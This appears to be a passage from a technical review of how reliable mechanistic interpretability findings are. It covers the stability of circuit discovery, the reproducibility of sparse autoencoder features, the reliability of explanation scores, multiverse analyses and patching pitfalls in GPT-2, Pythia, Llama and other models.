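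Here x is the original prompt, x_corr is a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, and Y measures the model's preference for the right answer. The score is the change in Y when the analyst replaces only what passes along that edge.

In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often close to half its mean. Exact patching requires separate runs of the model for every edge, so most researchers use a faster method called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP estimates the effect by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient, the rate at which Y responds to small changes in that activation. The standard deviation of an edge's EAP score often exceeded its mean.

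An average over many prompts can be reliable even when the scores vary widely between prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the relative error to about 10 per cent. But using a cutoff to decide which edges belong in the circuit can turn small errors in the averages into large differences between circuits. When many edges have average scores close to the cutoff, a small change can move some of them into the circuit and others out.

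To see how much the final circuits changed, the study drew 100 bootstrap datasets and ran a refined version of EAP, called EAP-IG, on each. It used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks:

- **Indirect object identification.** In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".
- **Subject–verb agreement.** The model should choose a singular or plural verb to match the noun.
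- **Greater-than.** Given the year in which something began, the model should complete the year it ended with a later one.

The first number in each cell below is the mean overlap between pairs of circuits. The second is the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the whole model. The paper gives figures for eight of the nine combinations.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
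|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.34 / 0.69 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 / 0.08 | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.69 / 0.75 |
| Greater-than | not given | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.21 |

The mean overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72 per cent of their edges. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Only GPT-2's agreement circuit meets this standard.

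An auditor needs to check both how much the circuits overlap and how often they give the same answer as the full model. The agreement circuits in the Llama models overlap more than most, but give a different answer from the full model on 75 to 80 per cent of prompts. An auditor who checked only the overlap would prefer them to the greater-than circuits, which change more but reproduce the model's answer on 79 per cent of prompts.

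Some of the instability may come from the small size of the circuits. The ones the paper lists for the Llama chat model, across various settings, have only 3 to 33 edges. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of 6/8 = 0.75, already below the suggested minimum. The overlap also counts every edge equally, so it could be low because minor edges change while the most important ones stay the same. The paper acknowledges this and suggests weighted measures. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes formed separate clusters, which could mean that several distinct circuits fit the data, or just that a few borderline edges are included or excluded together.

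Circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped by 0.79 on average, and those from paraphrased prompts by 0.80, both well above the bootstrap figure. The paper interprets this as evidence that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts. But the circuits also performed much better in those experiments. For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit error was 0.15 with new datasets and 0.66 with the bootstrap. A gap that large suggests something besides the sampling differed between the experiments, so the overlap figures aren't a sound basis for ranking the sources of variation.

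### A better estimator and separate templates

If the fast approximation adds noise, a better approximation should make circuits more stable. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tested this with a change to EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in K small steps and record the gradient g_k at each step. For one coordinate a of an edge's activation, the scores are

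EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0)/K × Σ g_k

CEAP: Σ g_k (a_{k+1} − a_k)

where both sums run from k = 0 to K − 1. EAP-IG gives every step the same weight. CEAP, the new method, weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. Suppose an activation barely changes for nine steps and then jumps in the tenth. EAP-IG takes 90 per cent of its average gradient from the nine steps in which almost nothing happened, while CEAP relies almost entirely on the tenth.

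Wu and colleagues compared CEAP with EAP-IG on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, using the same three tasks. For each task they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found a circuit from each set. Circuits from different sets overlapped more with CEAP than with EAP-IG, or about the same amount, and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. The estimator therefore accounts for some of the instability, but some remains with CEAP. Four sets also give only six pairs of circuits to compare.

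Rephrasing a prompt can change which circuit the model uses. Most circuit datasets mix several templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for nouns or names. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in different templates and found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt separately. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. In the other tasks they tested in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the models also used different circuits for different templates. In one case, they patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

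A circuit averaged over both groups may describe neither well. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. The overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts may not contradict this, because that experiment left out subject–verb agreement, where Wu and colleagues describe the split most fully, and compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts. Auditors can avoid the dispute by finding a circuit for each template. They can also draw bootstrap samples within each template, so that the mix of templates stays constant. If the circuits agree within templates but not between them, the finding may hold for a template even though it fails for the task.

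Wu and colleagues also show that some apparent instability comes from the formula used to score a circuit. They measure how badly a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour with

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

where Q is the change in the model's preference between the corrupted prompt and the original. If Q_model is only 0.01 and Q_circuit is 0.21, U is 20, although the two differ by just 0.2. On one agreement prompt, U was 0.27 with 31 edges and shot up to around 80 as the circuit grew. Extreme values mostly occurred on prompts where the full model's own preference barely changed. Before concluding that a circuit fails on some prompts, the auditor should look at the plain difference Q_circuit − Q_model as well.

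### Stable components with changing edges

In larger models, a circuit search may find stable components but unstable edges. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits that five chat models of 7 to 27 billion parameters use when they grade texts. For each of five kinds of judgement, including grammar, the sentiment of reviews, and which of two replies is better, they used 100 to 500 pairs of prompts. They checked the circuits by splitting the data in half.

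One study compared circuits for different judgement tasks in Gemma-3-12B, using the 200 strongest edges. The circuits for any two tasks shared about half or more of their components, and circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped at least as much as circuits for different tasks. This supports the study's claim that the tasks share mechanisms, since sampling noise would lower the overlap between tasks rather than raise it. In Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-27B, mostly the same components reappeared in both halves of the data, but the strongest edges varied.

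Feldhus and colleagues suggest that larger models send the judgement through several equivalent pathways. But near-ties between edge scores could produce the same pattern, and circuits share more components than edges by chance. Researchers could test each half's circuit on the other half's prompts. If both circuits still reproduce the model's judgements, the choice of edges matters less than it seems. Until then, the evidence better supports a claim about which components take part than one about how they are connected.

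Split-half overlap, the overlap between circuits found on two halves of the same data, indicates how much difference to expect from sampling noise alone. When Feldhus and colleagues rephrased the instructions, the new circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as the circuits from the two halves overlapped with each other, so the rephrasing had no visible effect beyond noise. Renaming the labels of the prompt's fields noticeably reduced the overlap.

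### Do explanation scores repeat?

The explanation scores in the previous section, in which one language model describes a feature and another tests the description, have a reliability problem of their own. The useful measure here is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

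σ²_between is the variance between features, and σ²_within is the variance when one feature is scored again. If features differ with a standard deviation of 0.1 and repeated scores for one feature also vary by 0.1, the ICC is 0.5. With the same noise but features that differ by 0.2, it rises to 0.8. A low ICC can therefore mean noisy scores or features that hardly differ, and the auditor should look at both variances.

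van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this for SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open chat model. They aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment and used four scores. Simulation asks the scoring model to predict how active the feature is at each token. Detection asks which texts activate it, and fuzzing asks whether the right tokens are marked. Purity checks whether the strongest activations fall on texts that match the description. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

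| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

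An ICC estimated from a sample can fall slightly below zero, which in practice means no reliability. Scores varied most with the random draw of examples and the text collection. For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the total variance, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7 per cent. If a paper compares two types of SAE using one draw from one text collection, the differences it reports may therefore come from the examples rather than the SAEs.

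Low agreement between text collections may reflect a specialised feature, such as one that is meaningful only in computer code, rather than an error. But van der Ben and colleagues found that the ten best features by simulation score also failed to repeat between the Pile and C4. Both are collections of general text, so specialisation is a less likely explanation.

Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four text collections, even though the scores of individual features changed a great deal. The comparison of trained and random networks in the previous section used a score much like fuzzing, the least reliable of the four scores overall. Unstable scores for individual features do not overturn that comparison, because it relied on distributions over 100 features. They are a serious problem for anyone who picks the ten best-explained features and studies those.

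van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check for this purpose. The auditor runs the scoring several times, changing one factor, by default the random draw, and computes two numbers. An ICC below 0.50 means that the scores are unreliable. The second number is the Jaccard overlap between the lists of top-scoring features, divided by the overlap expected by chance, and it should be at least 2.

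The second threshold is too lenient for short lists. With 250 features, two random lists of ten have an expected overlap of about 0.02. Sharing a single feature gives an overlap of 1/19, or about 0.05, which is more than twice chance. An auditor who plans to study particular features should check how many of them reappear when the measurement is repeated.

Averaging several draws improves reliability when the ICC is low but positive, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much. Detection on Pythia had a single-draw ICC of 0.18, so the average of five draws would have a reliability of about 0.52. On Apertus, where the ICC was 0.07, it would take about fourteen draws to pass the threshold. Simulation and purity had ICCs of zero or below, so the data give no reason to expect averaging to help.

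Comparing the descriptions cannot replace this check, because their wording stayed similar across runs even when the scores changed substantially. The study used one scoring model, one layer of each language model and small samples of features, so its ranking of the factors may not hold in other settings. The check is still easy to apply there, since the auditor only has to repeatedly run scoring code they already have.

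### Training the sparse autoencoder again

The checks so far have kept the SAE fixed. The next check is to train a second SAE on the same activations with a different seed. SAE features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one SAE need not correspond to feature 12 in the other, and the auditor has to match features between the two before checking whether they repeat.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing between two lists. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i in the first SAE and d′ⱼ that of feature j in the second, the algorithm chooses the pairing π that maximises

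Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d′_π(i))

They matched features once using the decoder and once using the encoder. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The similarities formed two clear clusters, close matches and poor ones, so the threshold is less arbitrary than it looks.

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same layer of a model can learn different features even if they differ only in their random starting weights. Two such SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared only 42 per cent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared 30 per cent. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. SAEs with more features agreed less, and longer training improved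 agreement.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs do not uncover one universal set of features. If an auditor finds no feature for a concept, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because a second SAE on the same layer might contain such a feature.

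*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* looked at the same problem one feature at a time. It trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, all on the same data in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, it counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, this time comparing decoder directions only. The estimated reappearance probability is

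p̂ = (number of SAEs with a match) / 95

About 52 per cent of features were stable (p̂ of at least 0.95), and about 10 per cent were unstable (p̂ of at most 0.05). The average p̂ was about 0.75, so a second SAE typically contained matches for about three quarters of the features in the first.

That is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42 or 30 per cent. The studies differ in the language model, the layer and the size of the dictionary, and the earlier one also required the encoders to match. One-to-one matching probably does not explain the gap, because in both studies it gave almost the same result as taking each feature's nearest neighbour. Neither study's result can replace a test of the SAE an auditor uses.

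The share of unstable features also depends on the type of SAE. The main GPT-2 experiment used TopK SAEs. An older type that penalises activity had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature. One of them reached the same explained variance as a TopK SAE, 0.902, with 4 per cent of its features unstable, compared with 12 per cent for the TopK SAE. Training TopK SAEs for longer did not remove the instability, which levelled off at about 8 per cent of features after 10 billion tokens.

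Few auditors can train 96 SAEs, and training only a few gives much weaker evidence. If five retrained SAEs all contain a match for a feature, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that its reappearance probability is above 0.55, because a feature with that probability would match all five times about 5 per cent of the time. To be equally confident that the probability is above 0.95, the auditor would need 59 matches out of 59.

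### Unstable features and the space they span

In GPT-2, the unstable features were active less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. Their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result back into the language model. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for how seldom the unstable ones are active. But the harm was averaged over ordinary text, so a feature for a rare and dangerous behaviour could have little effect on that average and still be the one an auditor needs.

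The paper's main claim is that unstable features may be different descriptions of the same region of activation space. For example, if activations vary within a flat plane, any two perpendicular axes in the plane can describe every point, and nothing in the data favours one pair over another. Two SAEs could then find the same plane but disagree on every direction within it.

A test on artificial data showed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different seeds can locate a shared region without consistently recovering the individual features in it. The data contained 80 features pointing in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the first 80 almost every time. The 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, although the SAEs still located the shared region much better than chance.

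For the real SAEs, the test is whether the main directions spanned by unstable features in one SAE also account for those in another. A squared version of the subspace score ‖Vᵀd‖ from the previous section measures this for many directions at once. If V now spans the subspace from SAE A, and the columns of X are the unstable features of SAE B, an auditor can compute

share = ‖VᵀX‖² / ‖X‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A share of 1 means that the subspace from A contains every unstable feature in B. In GPT-2, subspaces from one SAE accounted for the unstable features of the others nearly as well as for their own. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE also worked about equally well in another.

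But this subspace is large. The unstable features effectively spread over about 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. A subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions contains, on average, 60 per cent of the squared length of a random direction, so a share of 0.7 would be only slightly better than chance. The comparison is more informative when the subspace is smaller and random subspaces of the same size are used as a baseline. According to the paper, a shared region may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

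### What the auditor can claim

With a single SAE, the auditor can claim only that this dictionary contains a feature that is active on, say, refused requests. If the feature has close matches in most retrained SAEs, the auditor can also claim that this type of SAE repeatedly finds this direction in this layer. A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a fairly loose match, since each direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. The auditor should therefore check that the matched features are active on the same new prompts and that ablating them has similar effects. Even then, the feature may not be a basic unit of the model's computation, because SAEs can share a bias towards certain directions.

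If the feature does not reappear in the new SAE, its individual label should not be used to support a safety claim. The information it carried may still be spread over several of the new features. To test this, the auditor can choose a small group of new features that respond to refused requests and measure how much of the original direction lies in their subspace, compared with random groups of the same size. Choosing the group on one set of prompts and testing it on another keeps the selection from inflating the result.

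If SAEs trained with different seeds keep finding the same subspace, that is evidence of structure there, but it does not justify naming any single direction inside it. To test a claim that the subspace affects refusal, the auditor has to ablate the whole subspace and compare the effect with that of ablating random subspaces of the same dimension and similar variance.

An auditor who can train several SAEs can also combine them into one with more repeatable features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pooled features from many seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the features most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. The combined SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and contained fewer unstable features. It may leave out rare features, however, so a search for an unusual behaviour should also cover the discarded features.

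## Do other defensible analyses give the same explanation?

A measurement can give the same result on new prompts and still depend on settings that another competent analyst would have chosen differently. In the refusal example, the analyst could take activations at either of two token positions, use any of three neighbouring layers, count refusals by stock phrases or with a classifier, and ablate the direction at one layer or at all of them. These choices allow 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 analyses of the same checkpoint, and a paper usually reports one.

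In a multiverse analysis, the auditor lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, runs every combination, turns each result into a plain claim using a rule fixed beforehand, and counts how often the claim changes. The method comes from psychology, where researchers had shown that undisclosed choices in an analysis can make almost anything look significant.

The flip rate is the chance that two analyses drawn at random give different claims. Suppose ten analyses ask which layers matter most for refusal. Seven answer "late", two "early" and one "middle". Ten analyses form 45 pairs. The seven agree with one another in 21 pairs and the two in one pair, so 23 of the 45 pairs disagree and the flip rate is 0.51. In general,

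F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that give claim c. Here that is 1 − (7×6 + 2×1 + 1×0)/(10×9), which is again 0.51. The modal share, the fraction of analyses that give the commonest claim, is 0.7.

### 15,840 ways to find one circuit

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a multiverse analysis of circuit discovery in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of the system, and Mahale asked whether two analysts with the same model and the same software would file compatible accounts. The study varied seven settings, with every option taken from a published implementation:

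- the objective used to score edges (seven options);
- what replaces an activation when the analyst ablates it (seven);
- the kind of altered prompt that supplies the replacement (four, for the five replacement methods that need one);
- the metric that judges the circuit (four);
- the threshold that decides how large the circuit has to be (three);
- the wording of the prompts (two);
- the seed that selects which prompts to use (five).

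Five replacement methods, each paired with four kinds of altered prompt, plus two methods that need no altered prompt, make 22 combinations. The planned number of searches was therefore 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540. Judging each search by four metrics at three thresholds gives 18,480 specifications, or complete sets of choices. Searches using one of the seven objectives always crashed because of a software library error, which left 15,840 specifications.

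Of these, 8,279 found no circuit that met the threshold, and 7,561 produced a claim. A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine possible claims, each stating which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how widely the circuit spreads over the model (sparse, moderate or distributed).

The flip rate was 73.2 per cent, against a maximum of about 89 per cent with nine possible claims. Of the specifications that produced a claim, 41.1 per cent gave the most common one, "early layers, distributed", and 28.5 per cent gave the next most common, "late layers, sparse". An auditor who read only one of these analyses could easily have drawn the opposite conclusion from an auditor who read a different one.

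Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such evidence is fit to file. At tolerance α, a claim is "filable" if

modal share ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 20 per cent, at least 80 per cent of the analyses have to agree. The circuits fell far short of this, and so did simpler claims. Even when the explanation was written for people affected by a decision and could be only one of two statements, 72.9 per cent of the analyses gave the more common statement, and 39.5 per cent of pairs of analyses disagreed.

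The rule spares a regulator from deciding which analysis is correct. But a claim can pass it and still change often from one analysis to another. If 80 of 100 analyses give "late" and 20 give "early", the claim is filable at a tolerance of 20 per cent, yet the flip rate is 0.32. The modal share also depends on which analyses are on the list, and a company could raise it by adding near-copies of an analysis that gives its preferred answer. The auditor should therefore fix the list before seeing any results and look at both the modal share and the flip rate.

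### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

Much of the 73.2 per cent comes from comparing huge circuits with tiny ones. The circuit had 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the model's total, in 2,067 specifications and only ten edges in another 2,492. The 10,000-edge circuits all led to the same claim. It must have been "early layers, distributed", because no other claim about a widely spread circuit occurred close to 2,067 times. These circuits therefore account for two thirds of the specifications that led to the most common claim.

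Mahale tested for this by removing size from the claim, leaving only the dominant layers, and then comparing only circuits with the same number of edges.

| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All claims | 73.2% |
| All claims, same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Layers only | 57.3% |
| Layers only, same circuit size | 27.1% |
| Layers only, random circuits of the same size | 38.2% |

The 27.1 per cent is the fairest figure for disagreement about where the behaviour is located, but it averages over circuits of very different sizes. Circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges never disagreed with others of their size. For circuits of 2,000 edges or fewer, the flip rate was about 45 per cent, calculated from Mahale's results for each size. The average therefore understates disagreement among small circuits, which are the ones people can read and use as explanations.

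Random circuits flipped more often than discovered ones of the same size, which shows that the searches found some real structure. Before Mahale held size fixed, random circuits flipped less often than discovered ones, at 67.7 per cent on the full claim. They looked stable because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every component of GPT-2 small and always gives the same claim. An auditor comparing analyses that select different numbers of components should check the results within each size.

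The low overlap between circuits needs the same caution, because overlap depends on the circuits' relative sizes. The median pair shared only 4 per cent of its edges, but a ten-edge circuit entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit would have an overlap of 0.1 per cent.

Fixing any one setting didn't resolve the disagreement. The evaluation metric mattered most, and fixing any other setting left the flip rate above 70 per cent. Two analyses that used the same sample of prompts still disagreed 73.1 per cent of the time, so bootstrapping the prompts would have missed nearly all of this disagreement. Standardising the ablation method would lower the flip rate only to 70.1 per cent, even though Mahale found that the ablation method and the altered prompts together explained most of the variation in circuit size.

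### How far the result reaches

Mahale studied one model on one task, using one software library, and says a larger model could change the number in either direction. The threshold rule also discarded results unevenly. It kept nearly every circuit judged by comprehensiveness (how much removing the circuit harms the behaviour) but discarded 78 per cent of those judged by sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone). As a result, 52 per cent of the claims came from one of the four metrics.

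Mahale had fixed the plan for a replication with 924 searches on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026. No results seem to have been published since.

The measured flip rate could fall if the library included the defensible ablation methods it lacks, because those methods might usually give the most common answer. Mahale calls the rate a lower bound because these methods are missing, but that doesn't follow. Better-vetted circuits might also agree more. The smallest circuits got the right answer on only about 51 per cent of prompts, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve. An analyst who tested such a circuit alone would probably reject it, even if each setting was defensible. An auditor should discard circuits that can't do the task before computing the flip rate.

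### Settings that change the result in other methods

A much smaller comparison shows the same sensitivity in a newer model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* ran seven configurations of edge attribution patching on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. On the greater-than task, changing how the method combined scores and what it used to replace activations produced a circuit that had little in common with the typical one. The two circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared three of the 35 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.086. Yet they performed almost equally well, giving a different answer from the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts.

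On the indirect-object task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared edge among 14. This low overlap is weaker evidence of rival explanations, because both circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on about 69 per cent of prompts. For subject–verb agreement, all seven overlaps were at least 0.53, so the effect of the settings depends on the task.

An analyst using an SAE may not notice that they are choosing where to measure a feature's effect. To test whether a feature matters, people commonly ablate it at the token where it is most active and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) points out that this token depends on the SAE. If the same feature peaks at different tokens in two SAEs, the analyst measures its effect in two different places.

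Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights on Gemma-2-2B and another six on Gemma-3-1B, changing one training choice at a time. Because of the shared start, feature 12 in one SAE corresponded to feature 12 in the others. Two SAEs gave the same token for only 13.9 per cent of features in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3 per cent in Gemma-3-1B. Using more text lowered the agreement because there were more candidate tokens.

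Noël first measured features at each SAE's own preferred tokens. Disagreement between SAEs about particular features accounted for 7.6 per cent of the variance in Gemma-2-2B and 11.9 per cent in Gemma-3-1B. When Noël measured the same features at tokens where they were active in all six SAEs, the figures fell to 0.0 and 2.4 per cent. An auditor comparing two SAEs should likewise measure each feature at tokens where it is active in both. The final comparison covered only 93 features in one model and 53 in the other, and this method can't compare features that share no active tokens.

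### When a ranking depends on arbitrary units

Some methods give different answers even when the model's behaviour has not changed. The auditor should leave these methods out of the multiverse rather than count their disagreements.

The size of the gradient with respect to an attention head's weights can change even when the model's outputs don't. Analysts sometimes rank heads by this size, assuming that a larger gradient means a more important head. Where a head attends depends on the product of a query and a key. Doubling all the head's query weights and halving all its key weights changes the gradients but leaves this product, and therefore the model's outputs, the same. Let g be the rate at which the loss changes with the product. If the query is 2 and the key is 3, the gradients are 3g for the query and 2g for the key, with a combined size of about 3.6g. If the query is 20 and the key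 is 0.3, the product is still 6, but the combined size is about 20g.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that rescaling heads in this way can produce any ranking of them by gradient size, as long as none of the gradients is zero. In 66 tests on layers of text classifiers, Kim rescaled the heads and confirmed that the predictions stayed the same. In the median test, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients stayed in the top three. Rankings by ablation kept the same top three in all 66 tests, as they had to, because removing a head has the same effect on the output however its weights are scaled.

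The choice can make a large difference. Kim made two pruned versions of a sentiment classifier, each without the 22 heads ranked least important by gradient. One version used the ranking before rescaling and the other used the ranking after. The two lists of removed heads differed in four heads, but one model had 94.8 per cent accuracy and the other 50.9 per cent.

Many of the rescalings Kim chose were large, while the imbalances already present in the released models were mild. But even mild rescaling changed some rankings, and common methods for compressing models rescale weights in this way. The result applies to raw gradients of the weights. This simple rescaling cancels out in scores that multiply a gradient by an activation, so the result doesn't undermine edge attribution patching.

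### When several explanations pass every test

Even with better settings and more prompts, more than one explanation may remain. A finding is non-identifiable if several incompatible explanations meet all the criteria for a good one, even with unlimited data. For example, a small network might answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. It might compute "A or B" and "A and B", then answer "yes" if the first is true but not the second. It might instead compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then answer "yes" if either is true. Both explanations predict every output correctly, so the auditor has to look inside the network to choose between them.

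Even examining a network's internals may not identify a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested two approaches on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One approach is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what it computes. The other is to start with an algorithm and search for a place in the network that implements it. Both produced several incompatible explanations that passed the usual tests, including strict causal ones. The problem persisted with larger networks and different training, although all the networks were tiny compared with a language model. *How far can observation take us*, a forum post about another tiny network, found that inputs and outputs alone couldn't single out one subcircuit, even on inputs far from the training data.

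Noise can also make circuits change, so unstable results don't prove that a finding is non-identifiable. An auditor can partly distinguish the two explanations by running the analyses on more prompts. If the circuits from two analyses become more alike, noise caused at least part of the difference. If each circuit stops changing but the two still differ, and both still pass the tests, the evidence doesn't determine which one is right.

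Sometimes the data can't separate two explanations because the properties they describe almost always occur together. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examined a method for finding attention heads responsible for social bias in two chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The method prompts a model to choose between two social groups, labels each reply as fair or unfair, and scores each head's contribution to each kind of reply. The scores were very reliable, with split-half correlations of about 0.95. But in the Qwen model they also correlated at −0.95 with scores based only on reply length, which suggested that the heads tracked length.

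Alam tested this by asking the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length. Among the brief replies, length explained only 1 per cent of the variation in the heads' score, so the length explanation was wrong. But this didn't establish the bias explanation. In 59 of 60 brief replies, the label "unfair" coincided with naming one of the social groups, partly because under the labelling rule a reply had to name a group to count as unfair. The heads might respond to bias or just to the name. To find out, the auditor would need fair replies that name a group, unfair ones that don't, and a labelling rule that allows both.

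### How a successful patch can name the wrong cause

Intervening on the model usually gives better evidence than a correlation, but a patch can produce the right answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed this in 2023 for subspace patching, in which the analyst replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction.

For example, suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is −1 when the prompt mentions a king and 1 when it mentions a queen, but the later layers don't use it. The second is 0 on all ordinary prompts, but raising it to 1 would make the later layers change the answer from "he" to "she". Patching the first number does nothing because the later layers don't use it, and patching the second does nothing because it is 0 in both prompts.

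Now patch along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The king's activation is x = (−1, 0) and the queen's is y = (1, 0), so the patched activation is

x′ = x + (v·(y − x))v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the model answers "she". This will work on every such pair of prompts. On ordinary prompts, however, the second number never changes and the later layers don't use the first, so the model doesn't use the diagonal to represent gender. An analyst could still reasonably conclude from the patching result that it does. Patching the two numbers separately would have exposed the mistake.

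Another group of researchers disputed how often this happens in practice. It is hard to settle, because in a real model nobody knows which successful patches used the right mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each artificial unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a direction, and b is set just above the highest value that u·x reaches on any of the test prompts. The unit therefore stays at zero on all of those prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but a patch can push x far enough to switch it on. If turning off the hidden pathway reverses a successful patch, the success depended on that pathway.

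Liu and Chen paid particular attention to distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it produces the intended answer. Training rewards any direction that does this. When the planted pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes on a task about "he" and "she" relied mostly on those pathways. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen.

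They also prevented DAS from using the directions that carried the main gender signal. It still succeeded on roughly 8 to 26 per cent of examples on average, and most of those successes came from the planted pathways. An auditor who saw only that DAS had changed the answer would have attributed the change to the wrong mechanism.

Circuit searches may have a similar weakness. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, another forum post, presents evidence that a pruning method can return circuits that weren't in the original model.

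### Catching the wrong mechanism

Checking whether the patched activation looks normal where the patch was made didn't work well as a safeguard. On the gender task, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary activations than patches that succeeded properly, possibly because the planted pathway let a small patch change the answer.

Liu and Chen had more success checking what the patch did to later layers. They recorded each later neuron's normal range on ordinary prompts that led to the same answer, then reran the patched model while keeping every later neuron within its range. If the answer lost most of its support, the patch had relied on abnormal activity. When individual neurons left their normal range, the test ranked a patch that succeeded through the wrong mechanism above a genuine success 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and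 task (chance is 50 per cent). When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to between 39 and 70 per cent in the three larger models. More elaborate versions of the test helped in some models, but none was reliable everywhere.

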